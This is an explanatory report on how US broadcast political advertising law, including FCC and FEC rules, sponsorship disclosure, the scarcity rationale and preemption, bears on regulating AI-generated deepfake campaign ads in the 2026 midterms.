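# What Broadcast Political Advertising Rules Teach About Regulating AI-Generated Campaign Content

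## Political ads, their regulators and synthetic media

The United States has regulated political advertising on the air since the Radio Act of 1927. The act required a station that let one candidate on the air to offer rivals the same chance. It also barred stations from censoring candidates and made them announce who had paid for a program. Congress carried those duties into the Communications Act of 1934, and in the early 1970s it added a discounted rate for candidates and a right for federal candidates to buy time. Stations must also keep a public file on the political time they sell.

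Most states have recently passed laws on campaign ads that artificial intelligence (AI) generated or altered, and federal courts have blocked several of them. Anyone drafting another such law faces questions that broadcasters and their regulators have argued over for decades, such as whose name the audience should hear and whether a station is liable for a false ad that it had to run. Not all of the old answers apply, because broadcast rules bind stations and an ad can now reach millions of people without airing on one.

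### How an ad reaches a viewer

To buy time on broadcast television or radio, a campaign's media buyer asks a station what it has for sale. The station must reply with a written statement of the kinds of spots it sells, its rates, and the odds that another advertiser will displace a cheap spot, according to the *Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026), a handbook for stations from the communications law firm Lerman Senter. The buyer then books the spots and delivers the finished ad, so station staff can review it before it airs.

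Cable networks sell ad time across the country, while local cable operators insert ads into the breaks their own subscribers see. Streaming services sell slots inside programs delivered over the internet, and they can often choose which households see a given ad. The industry calls this connected television, or CTV, and the category includes apps such as Hulu and YouTube on a smart TV. On social media, the advertiser uploads the video, picks an audience and pays the platform to show it. The advertiser can also post the video without paying and leave supporters, opponents and reporters to spread it.

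Broadcast television still receives the largest share of political ad spending. AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising, projected total spending of $11.6 billion for the 2026 election cycle, with $5.6 billion (48%) going to broadcast. Spending in the 2022 midterm cycle totaled $8.9 billion.

### Candidate ads and third-party ads

A candidate ad is one that a candidate or the candidate's authorized committee buys. Any other political ad is a third-party ad, whether the buyer is a party, an advocacy group or a political action committee (PAC), which raises money to influence elections.

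Advertisers other than candidates are a large part of the political ad market. In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, ranked the 25 biggest spenders in congressional and gubernatorial races over two weeks of May 2026. Sixteen were not candidates. The biggest spender was a candidate, Tom Steyer, who put almost $30 million into the California governor's race in those two weeks. But in the Michigan Senate race, two outside groups accounted for more than 95% of the spending.

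Stations have different obligations to candidates than to third parties, though viewers may not notice which kind of ad they are watching. A station may not edit a candidate's ad or reject it because of its content. During the last 45 days of a primary campaign and the last 60 days of a general election campaign, it must charge the candidate no more than its most favored commercial advertiser pays for comparable time. Commercial stations must also sell a reasonable amount of time to candidates for federal office, though not to state and local candidates. Third parties have none of these rights. A PAC pays the market rate even if its ad contains a candidate's face or voice, as Lerman Senter points out, and the station may refuse to sell it time. However, an ad that a party pays for and coordinates with a candidate, within federal election rules, gets the candidate's discount.

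Legal liability also depends on whether a candidate or a third party is behind the ad. The Supreme Court has held that because a station cannot censor a candidate's ad, it is immune from lawsuits over the ad's content. That immunity does not cover third-party ads, so a candidate defamed by a PAC can threaten to sue the station too, as communications lawyers explain in Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*. A state AI law can therefore require stations to refuse deceptive third-party ads without contradicting the federal ban on censorship, but stations could not obey both laws if the state required the same for candidate ads.

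### The FCC, the FEC and the states

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations. A broadcast license lets a station transmit on a particular frequency, at a particular power, from a particular place, for up to eight years, but the station does not own the frequency. The FCC renews the license if it finds that the station has served the public interest. It can also fine a station, order it to refund an overcharged candidate, or revoke its license for repeatedly refusing to give federal candidates reasonable access. Television networks do not need licenses, though many own stations that do. Streaming services and websites do not need them either.

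The Federal Election Commission (FEC) oversees money in races for Congress and the presidency. Its rules govern who may give and how much, what committees must report, and which ads must disclose who paid for them. Those duties apply to whoever spends the money, whether on television or online, while the FCC's political rules mostly apply to the station.

States run elections and regulate campaigns for state and local office. Their laws on AI-generated campaign content also cover some ads about federal candidates, and the federal government has no comparable rules. Broadcast Law Blog reports that the FCC, the FEC and Congress each considered national rules on AI in political ads under the Biden administration but adopted none.

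These powers can all apply to a single ad. Suppose that a Senate candidate in Texas buys a 30-second ad on a Houston station. FCC rules determine what the station may charge and whether it may refuse the ad. FEC rules determine what the campaign must disclose about itself, and Texas law may also apply if the ad contains a fabricated scene. If the campaign runs the same ad on a social platform, the FCC's rules no longer apply. Even for a broadcaster, the FCC's discounted rate does not apply to ads that a station sells only on its website.

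### Notices and records

Political disclosure rules use two instruments, one of which is a notice inside the ad. The oldest such notice is the sponsorship identification, which announces who paid for a broadcast. Federal candidates add a stand-by-your-ad statement, in which they name themselves and the office they seek and say that they approved the message. The AI label, which most state laws on AI ads use, is also a notice.

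Records of political ads are kept separately from the ads themselves, for people who look for them. The main broadcast example is the station's political file. It lists requests for political airtime, the buyers, the prices and the times, and anyone may inspect it, including rival candidates. Online platforms have built ad libraries that serve part of the same purpose. Tuquero used Meta's ad library to report, in the June 2026 article *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, that a conservative nonprofit's AI-generated ads had appeared on Facebook screens roughly 1.4 million times.

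An on-screen notice reaches viewers while they watch the ad, but it takes up the advertiser's screen space, and courts treat that as compelled speech. A public record leaves the ad unchanged, but it helps viewers only if a journalist or an opponent reads it and speaks up in time. The political file also has no entry for how an ad was made, so nobody can use it to find synthetic ads.

### Synthetic media and deepfakes

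Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI or other digital tools generated or altered. The term covers much that needs no regulation, such as a generated factory floor that saves the cost of a film crew, or a voice track with the hiss removed by software. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media depicting a person saying or doing something they did not. The 2024 robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary was an audio-only deepfake.

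Campaigns in the 2026 cycle used AI across this whole range. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) describes two cases in which AI put a politician in a scene that never happened. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, posted videos of himself saving the city as Batman, and deepfakes showed Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. Pratt was advertising himself in a scene nobody could take for real, while Massie's opponents were inventing conduct for him. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey is closer to Pratt, since his own campaign generated a video of him boxing Donald Trump (Caldwell, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, 2026).

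The Republican Senate primary in Texas produced cases that are harder to classify. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, describes an ad in which the campaign of Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, showed his rival John Cornyn happily dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, Jasmine Crockett. Small text at the end labeled some of the video as satire. Cornyn's campaign put another rival, Wesley Hunt, in fake scenes with a Pomeranian to suggest that he was a show dog. Few viewers would take the dog scenes literally, but the dance could fool more of them. Crockett's own campaign would not directly answer reporters who asked whether AI had made an image of her with a huge crowd. Such an image doesn't impersonate a rival, but voters might rely on it as evidence of her support.

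Many state laws apply to "materially deceptive media", meaning synthetic media that a reasonable viewer would take as authentic. That test assumes that the harm comes from being fooled. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know the footage is synthetic. If she is right, a definition based on realism leaves out some harmful ads. In the same article, Nate Persily of Stanford Law School says the bigger worry is that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

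### Spending in the 2026 midterms

Advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads, which is a share of the number of ads, not of spending. These figures come from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short Nieman Lab notice that credits Loreben Tuquero of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization. The notice doesn't explain how the figures were calculated.

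The figure fits the end of a series that the Wesleyan Media Project published during the year, and the project may well be its source, although Deck does not name it. In May the project had found 33 ads generated or enhanced with AI, with $19.7 million spent on them. By early September the count was 164 ads and just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October it was 220 ads and at least $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads on the September list, and Democratic ones sponsored 11%. Most of the ads carried no AI label.

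Under its public method, the project lists an ad if the ad's disclaimer mentions AI, if the press or AdImpact has reported AI in it, or if the project's coders suspect AI and the team confirms it. The dollar figure is AdImpact's estimate of what sponsors spent to run the listed ads on broadcast television, connected TV (CTV) and digital outlets. It covers the cost of showing the ads, not of making them, so an ad with one generated shot can count in full. The project says each time it reports the total that it is an undercount, because coders catch obvious deepfakes and miss subtle ones. Counts can differ widely for this reason. After Massie lost his primary in May, The Fulcrum reported that NBC News had tracked at least 15 AI campaign ads since November 2025, while the Wesleyan list already held 33.

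The multiple of 3,000 deserves little weight because it implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 at most, and a few missed ads from that year would shrink the ratio enormously. It is much safer to say that spending rose from very little. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the 2024 level at virtually nothing, and a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found that campaigns were still wary of generative AI in 2025 because they feared a bad reaction. Even $187 million is under 2% of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact projected for the whole cycle.

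### The Talarico ad

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an 85-second video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. It shows a lifelike synthetic Talarico smiling at the camera in front of a Texas flag. A narrator announces a dramatic reading of his most memorable tweets, and the synthetic Talarico begins to read.

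In the first tweet of the transcript the NRSC published, Talarico calls radicalized white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. In the next, he is proud that his office was the first in the Texas Capitol to put pronouns on its business cards. He then says that in his faith God is non-binary, and that as a white man he is susceptible to radicalization himself. In the last, he recalls being the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004. A second voice echoes phrases such as "white men" and "white boy". The tweets appear on screen over the figure's mouth, according to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, and a popular internet scream plays after the final one.

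Talarico wrote the tweets, most of them in 2021 and one in 2013, but he never read them aloud for a camera. Between tweets, the synthetic Talarico also makes remarks that Dale found no evidence the real one ever made: "So true, so true," "Oh I love this one too!" and, after a passage on faith and race, "Should have been a preacher." The ad thus combines his real words with an invented performance and an invented attitude toward those words. The invented attitude is the hardest part to defend. A person close to the committee told Dale that the ad only visualized Talarico's real words, but had no comment on the added remarks.

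The ad carries a notice, the words "AI GENERATED", which appears in small type in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start. It then shrinks and fades for more than a minute while the figure speaks, and returns slightly larger and darker for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the face and voice very good and thought most people would not immediately know that the video was fake. He missed the notice himself on first viewing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University saw the notice as a sign that campaigns were starting to use synthetic media openly, so long as they told viewers.

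The NRSC made the ad and published it under its own name, which makes it a third-party ad by a party committee. In its release, the committee calls the video a digital ad and mentions no purchase of airtime. It posted the video on social media, and news coverage spread it further. A count of ad spending would therefore include little or nothing for one of the best-known deepfakes of the year.

Talarico won the seat in November. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, names him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, though a single result cannot show how the ads affected his vote. Massie, who lost, thought the deepfake of him had worked very well on older voters.

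In the last months of the race Paxton, by then Talarico's Republican opponent, released an ad in which a synthetic Talarico delivers some of the Democrat's most controversial statements. Axios reported that the remarks had a real basis but that the ad changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context. The technique is close to the NRSC's, but the buyer is a candidate. If Paxton offered a station that ad with his own spoken approval in it, the station could not reject it for using a synthetic Talarico. The station could reject the NRSC's ad, and would have a reason to, because it could be sued over the words the committee attributed to Talarico.

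## Finding the legal authority for a rule

A single rule covering both the NRSC's ad and Paxton's would have to bind a party committee, a candidate, television stations and social platforms, and no federal agency has power over all four. Congress based its political broadcasting rules on the power to license stations. Whether lawmakers can copy those rules for synthetic media depends partly on why the license mattered and how far its effect extends.

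### The license and the scarcity rationale

In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Commerce Department, which then licensed radio stations, could not punish a station for leaving its assigned frequency. Stations then switched frequencies as they liked, and many interfered with one another's signals. The Radio Act of 1927 ended this by making every license depend on the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that Congress kept in the Communications Act. Because broadcasters, unlike newspaper publishers, need a license, Congress could attach duties to it.

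In Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969), the Supreme Court explained why the First Amendment allows such duties. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a program in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential nominee. FCC rules entitled Cook to free time to reply, but the station refused his request. The Court also reviewed a companion rule that required a station that endorsed a candidate in an editorial to offer the candidate's opponents time to answer.

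The Court upheld both rules without a dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that many more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, and that if all of them transmitted, nobody would hear anything. The government therefore has to choose among applicants, and nobody has a constitutional right to a license or to exclusive use of a frequency. It may make license holders share their frequencies and air views they would rather leave out, because the public's interest in hearing those views outweighs the station's interest in excluding them. Lawyers call this argument the scarcity rationale.

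It also lets the government meet a milder constitutional test. A law that regulates speech by its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test. When the FCC proposed an AI rule in 2024, it argued that a content-based rule for broadcasters faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than it needs to.

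### Print, cable and the internet

In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The law closely resembled the rules the Court had upheld for radio five years earlier in Red Lion. The Court reasoned that choosing what to print is the editor's job, and it did not mention Red Lion in its opinion.

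In Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1994), the government argued that cable television resembled broadcasting because a few companies controlled what viewers could see. The Court answered that Red Lion depended on the physics of radio, where two signals on one frequency interfere with each other, and not on market conditions. Cable signals do not interfere in that way, and an operator can add channels. In Reno v. ACLU (1997), the Court found no scarcity on the internet either, because anyone with a connection can publish. Congress has applied the equal opportunities rule to the channels that cable operators control themselves, but the government cannot defend it there by citing a shortage of frequencies.

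Some critics think the scarcity rationale was wrong even for radio. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that land and paper are scarce too, yet nobody thinks the government should therefore supervise what people write on paper. He said that interference arises when no one owns a frequency, and that the government could prevent it by selling frequencies and enforcing the owners' rights. Congress accepted part of this argument in 1993, when it let the FCC auction frequencies for mobile phones.

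Other critics accept that scarcity once mattered but say it has ended. The FCC took this view in 1987, when it dropped the fairness doctrine, which required stations to present contrasting views on public controversies. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the FCC to repeal the two rules that Red Lion had upheld, because the agency had failed to justify keeping them. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2009 that Red Lion's legal basis was doubtful. But the Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion, and the remaining political broadcasting rules rely on it.

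The best defense of those rules today is that broadcasters hold a government privilege and can reasonably be given public duties in return. The government still keeps everyone else off a station's frequency, and it gave most television licenses away without an auction. This defense holds however many channels a viewer has, but it doesn't support a rule on streaming services, which don't hold the privilege.

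The license also gives the government leverage over the news. *Disney and ABC sue FCC on First Amendment grounds* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the companies are challenging an FCC order that put ABC through early license renewal. A federal judge has since barred the agency from pursuing the early renewal while the case continues, according to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC*. Brendan Carr, the Republican who became FCC chairman in January 2025, had earlier called reviewing the public interest standard a high priority, according to Broadcast Law Blog. An AI rule built on the same broad standard would give any chairman another reason to look into a station's political ads.

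States cannot use the scarcity rationale, because they do not license broadcasters. A state law on synthetic campaign media has to rest on the state's general powers over elections and fraud, so it does not start with the milder First Amendment test that the FCC can claim for its own rules.

### The FCC's proposal of July 2024

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a national AI label for political ads on the air. Bloomberg Law's *AI Use in Political Ads Would Have to Be Divulged* (2024) reported that the vote was 3–2. It followed party lines, with Republicans Carr, then a commissioner, and Nathan Simington voting no.

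Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a station's duty would have begun when it agreed to sell the airtime. The station would tell the buyer that an ad with AI-generated content needs an on-air notice, and ask whether the ad contained such content. It could rely on the answer. The commission asked the public what should happen if the buyer never replied, or if a "credible third party" told the station that the buyer's answer was wrong.

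If the buyer said the ad used AI, the station would air a standard notice just before or during the ad, saying that the message "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". Radio stations would have to speak the sentence. Television stations could speak it or show it for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% as tall as the picture. The station would also put the sentence in its political file, which does not currently record which ads used AI.

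The rule would have applied to candidate ads and issue ads, in state as well as federal races. Besides broadcast stations, it would have covered channels that cable, satellite television and satellite radio companies control themselves. It would also have covered programs that a studio in the United States sends to a foreign station for broadcast back into the United States. Network programs were harder, because a local station never deals with the buyer of an ad that a network has placed inside a show. The FCC asked whether a yearly request to the network would be enough. The proposal did not ban or restrict synthetic media.

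No statute required the FCC to do this. The commission relied mainly on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules that the public interest requires, and noted that it had used the same section to adopt rules on broadcast contests. It also cited its long-standing policy that stations must take reasonable measures to keep false, misleading or deceptive matter off the air. For cable operators, which section 303(r) does not cover, it turned to section 315, which contains the equal opportunities and political file requirements. But section 315 imposes programming duties only for candidate ads, and the commission asked whether that left it without power over issue ads.

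### Carr's dissent and the fate of the docket

Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, argued that Congress had given the FCC a few specific jobs in political advertising: securing equal access, keeping the public file and disclosing sponsors. He said a general power to serve the public interest could not add to that list. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. He also thought the proposal conflicted with the no-censorship rule, since a station might have to refuse a candidate's ad because it lacked a label.

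His other legal argument was that only the FEC may regulate disclosures in federal campaign ads. He cited a 1988 ruling that the Postal Service could not add its own disclaimers to mailed appeals for political contributions. The precedent is close but not exact, because it concerned notices of who was behind a mailing, while an AI label describes how someone made the ad. The FEC weakened the argument further two months later, when it declined to write an AI rule. That did not expand the FCC's powers, so the objection based on the FCC's short list of duties was the greater threat to the proposal.

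Carr's best-known objection was that the FCC's authority extended to broadcast, cable and satellite, but not to streaming video or social media. The same synthetic ad would carry a government notice on a television station and none on a streaming service, and viewers might take the missing notice as a sign that the online version was real. S&P Global's *US broadcasters mull impact to political ads from FCC's AI effort* (2024) likewise described the internet and social media as the main channel for AI-generated ads, and one that agencies could not regulate. The FCC's rule would not have covered the NRSC's Talarico video, which spread on social media.

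A partial rule can still be worth having, since broadcast television takes the largest share of political spending. A worse fault was that the FCC's definition covered almost any computer-generated image or sound depicting a person or event. Carr predicted that lawyers would tell clients to put the notice on every ad to be safe. Pillsbury, a law firm, pointed out that most state laws require a label only for deceptive AI. A station in one of those states might have had to run two differently worded notices in one short ad. FIRE, a free-speech group, urged the FCC to drop the proposal, arguing that public worry about AI did not come from broadcast advertising.

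The final comments were due on September 19, 2024. On October 7, Carr told a Federalist Society webinar that he saw no way for the rule to take effect before the election (Neenan, 2024). He became chairman after the election. The FCC has not issued a final rule in the proceeding, MB Docket 24-211.

### The FEC and fraudulent misrepresentation

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had already petitioned the FEC, on July 13, 2023, to apply the Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the group wanted a rule against candidates or their agents using deliberately false AI-generated content to misrepresent other candidates or parties. Candidates would have stayed within the law if their ads clearly stated that the content was AI-generated and did not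 show real events.

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that 52 members of Congress signed a joint comment in favor of a rule and also wanted disclaimers on ads made with generative AI. The commissioners disagreed about their own powers. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, told Axios (2024) that the FEC's authority was "limited, but it's not nonexistent" and that the agency should go ahead.

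On September 19, 2024, the FEC voted 3–1, with two abstentions, not to write a new rule on AI (Torchinsky and Roberts, *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*). It then voted 5–1 to approve an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without adding to it. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) states that the ban on such misrepresentation applies whatever technology is used, including AI. Two Democratic commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called this an important and bipartisan step (*Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*). When the agency published the draft, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, had accused it of preparing to "punt" (*FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*).

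The ban is narrow, and the interpretive rule did not widen it. One part forbids federal candidates and their employees and agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The other part forbids anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* recounts that even supporters of Public Citizen's petition conceded that the first part does not cover political action committees.

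So the law would do little about the Talarico ads. The NRSC put its own name on its video and was not asking for money as Talarico. The first part covers federal candidates like Paxton, and Public Citizen would say that he spoke as Talarico by putting words in Talarico's mouth. But an ad that names Paxton as its sponsor does not pretend to come from Talarico's campaign. The New Hampshire robocall fits better because its listeners were supposed to believe Biden was addressing them. Even there, the first part would apply only if the person responsible had worked for a rival candidate.

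The agency is unlikely to go further on its own. Discussion at the September meeting suggested that most commissioners thought they lacked the authority to issue broader AI rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. A federal label for synthetic campaign ads would therefore have to come from Congress.

### Bills in Congress

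Congress could regulate AI-generated campaign ads without relying on the scarcity rationale. The Federal Election Campaign Act already requires disclaimers on some political ads, both online and on television, and courts have upheld similar disclosure duties without relying on the scarcity of radio frequencies. An AI provision in the same act could bind an ad's sponsor wherever the ad ran. It would cover only federal races, leaving state and local races and ballot measures to the states.

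Two bills have come closest. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Josh Hawley introduced with colleagues in 2023, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. It would exempt satire and news reporting and let a candidate sue for an injunction and damages. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, from Klobuchar and Republican Lisa Murkowski, would instead require a notice on political ads substantially generated by AI and leave enforcement to the FEC. The Senate Rules Committee approved both in May 2024, but neither got a full Senate vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended.

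Senator Mike Lee's Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act would have stopped the FCC from finishing its AI rule, but the bill became unnecessary once Carr took over the agency.

Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025. No such ban had become law by June 30, 2026, when the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law "does not yet regulate these kinds of ads". Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

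### Federal election law and state rules

More than 30 states have passed deepfake laws to fill the gap, by Wiley Rein's count. Where those laws cover candidates for Congress, valid federal law may preempt, or displace, them. The Federal Election Campaign Act preempts "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office". Read literally, that would preempt every state deepfake law as it applies to a Senate race.

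Courts have read them much more narrowly. They have struck down state rules on money in federal races, such as a Minnesota program that offered public funds to congressional candidates who agreed to limit their spending, but have left in place general laws that also affect campaigns. In 2023, for example, a federal appeals court allowed Minnesota to investigate WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, under the state's consumer protection law. Under the FEC's regulation, the act displaces state law on committee registration, disclosure of committees' finances, and limits on giving and spending, but states may still punish voting fraud and similar offenses.

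An AI law could fall on either side of that line. A ban on deceiving voters with a forged recording resembles the fraud laws that states may keep. A required label looks more like the disclaimers that federal law already prescribes for federal ads. In a 2012 advisory opinion, the FEC concluded that the act displaced a New Hampshire disclosure law for telephone polls that federal campaigns commissioned about federal candidates. A campaign could use that opinion against a state's AI label. The state could reply that the FEC has no AI disclaimer for the label to contradict. The question is unsettled. Wiley Rein reports that courts struck down California's and Hawaii's deepfake laws under the First Amendment, so those rulings do not answer it. A careful drafter would include a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court rules that it cannot cover federal candidates.

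### The 2025 executive order and the preemption bills

Congress could also expressly override state AI laws. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but it exempted those with criminal penalties. An analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee named Washington and Montana as states that would have lost their election deepfake laws, because both relied on civil lawsuits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

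President Trump then turned to the executive branch. In his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. The order also made states with laws on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. It "does not itself preempt state laws" (VanDruff and Gorecki, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025), and a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order.

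The order shields some topics from the administration's proposed legislation, including child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but it does not mention elections, so state election laws are unprotected. The Commerce list must include laws that force AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A campaign that uses an image generator might count as a deployer, and an AI label is a compelled disclosure. The most likely effect for a state is that the Justice Department could join the campaigns and platforms already willing to sue.

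The order also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Carr, who had argued in 2024 that the agency could not require a label on a political ad, said the agency would open the proceeding and that he was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The agency had already raised the idea of displacing state AI laws in a notice of inquiry in September 2025. California's attorney general and 23 others objected in a joint letter, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A standard for AI models would in any case govern what companies disclose about their systems, while most state election laws govern what campaigns disclose about an ad.

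The other agency is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement on state laws that make AI models alter their truthful outputs, and argued that federal law displaces such laws when they conflict with it. That argument fits a ban on deceptive deepfakes poorly, because the ban covers false depictions and punishes the person who spreads them instead of requiring changes to the model.

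The newest bill would affect election laws even less. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft with a three-year ban on some state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ban covers state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A law on campaign ads regulates how people use a finished model, so the ban as worded would not cover it, though the draft is still open to revision.

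## Identifying who paid for an ad

Broadcast political ads already identify their sponsors, and federal candidates add a stand-by-your-ad statement. An AI label would add to these disclosures. In 2002 Congress tied the candidate's statement to the price of airtime, so the statement is the closest precedent for a rule that rewards campaigns for labeling synthetic media.

### From the Radio Act to the payola amendments

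The Radio Act required any station that took money, or anything else of value, for airing a program to announce who had paid for it or supplied it. Congress had a model in a 1912 postal law that required newspapers to mark paid articles as advertisements. In 1934 it moved the radio provision, nearly unchanged, into section 317 of the Communications Act. The provision was meant to let listeners know when a program was paid for, but it did not require the sponsor or the station to vouch for what the program said.

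Section 317 covered payments to stations. In 1959 and 1960, congressional investigators found that record companies had been paying disc jockeys directly to play their songs, a practice known as payola. Because the money went to the disc jockeys, the stations had nothing to announce. The FCC responded in March 1960 by declaring that stations must also disclose the free records they received, and broadcasters protested.

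Congress settled the matter in amendments later that year. Employees and producers who take such payments must now tell the station or risk a criminal charge. The station must use "reasonable diligence" to learn about payments from its employees and from the people it deals with directly. It does not have to announce ordinary free records. But for political programs, the FCC may still require a station to name anyone who supplied free film, scripts or other material to induce it to air the program. So a committee could not hide its name by giving a station a synthetic video instead of buying airtime.

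### What a station must announce

The FCC requires the announcement to say that the ad was "sponsored", "paid for" or "furnished", and by whom. According to Lerman Senter, a political ad must do more than name its sponsor, and the wording must make clear that a committee is a legal entity and not an informal group. The firm cites a large radio company that paid a $540,000 penalty after it ran ads promoting a hydroelectric project by name without identifying the utility behind it.

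A television ad about a candidate must show the sponsor's name for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the picture's height. An ad of five minutes or less needs one sponsorship announcement. In 2024, the FCC proposed an on-screen AI label with the same minimum size and duration.

The station is responsible for the announcement. If a sponsor leaves it out and refuses to add it, the station may insert it and bill the sponsor. It may do this even in a candidate ad, and even if the announcement covers part of the candidate's message. A station could add a missing AI label in the same way, which bears on Carr's objection that a label would make stations reject candidate ads. However, a station knows who paid it but usually doesn't know how the ad was made. The sponsorship duty also comes from the same statute as the no-censorship rule, so neither overrides the other. An AI label required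 only by an FCC rule or a state law would have a weaker claim to an exception from the no-censorship rule.

Federal election law separately requires advertisers, rather than stations, to include a notice in ads that ask for contributions or urge people to elect or defeat a federal candidate. If no candidate authorized the ad, it must say so, name the group that paid, and give the group's address, telephone number or website. On television and radio, someone must also say aloud that the group is responsible for the content.

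### Groups with uninformative names

All of these notices can be accurate and still give the viewer very little information. Advertisers in Maine's 2026 Senate race included One Nation, Duty and Honor, Unrig Our Economy and Pine Tree Results PAC, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). One station's 2020 folder of political buyers, in the FCC's *Political Files*, lists Change Now, Open Maine Now and the One for All Committee. *Reading the Fine Print*, a study of disclosure in issue ads, gives "Californians Against Higher Taxes" as a typical example and describes such names as a way to lend credibility to a less popular backer.

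The gap exists because section 317 concerns whoever buys the time, and the group, rather than its donors, buys the time. Pine Tree Results received $2.5 million from the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, but its sponsor line doesn't have to name him. Viewers can find his name in the reports that PACs file with the FEC, but nonprofits such as Duty and Honor generally don't have to name their donors.

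Lesenyie tested disclosures of this kind in randomized experiments, reported in a University of California policy brief. In most cases, an ad that named only a group that hid its backers worked no differently from an ad with no disclosure.

People have repeatedly asked the FCC to look beyond an ad's named sponsor to its funders. In 1980 Californians voted on a measure to restrict smoking in public places, and a committee called Californians Against Regulatory Excess ran ads against it, mostly with tobacco company money. Supporters of the measure asked stations to name the companies. The stations refused, and both the FCC and the federal appeals court in Washington backed them. In the court's decision, Loveday v. FCC (1983), Judge Robert Bork concluded that Congress had not meant to turn stations into investigators.

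In 1996 FCC staff considered a similar complaint about ads against an Oregon tobacco tax. They said a station may rely on an ad buyer's plausible assurance that it is the true sponsor, unless someone gives the station credible, unrefuted evidence that the buyer is acting at another party's direction. The staff found such evidence in the Oregon case and concluded that the announcement should have named the Tobacco Institute, an industry group. This kind of evidence is rare because it has to show control as well as funding. In 2014 watchdog groups complained about stations that had run ads from super PACs financed wholly or mostly by one person. The staff rejected the complaints, in part because the groups had not first taken their evidence to the stations.

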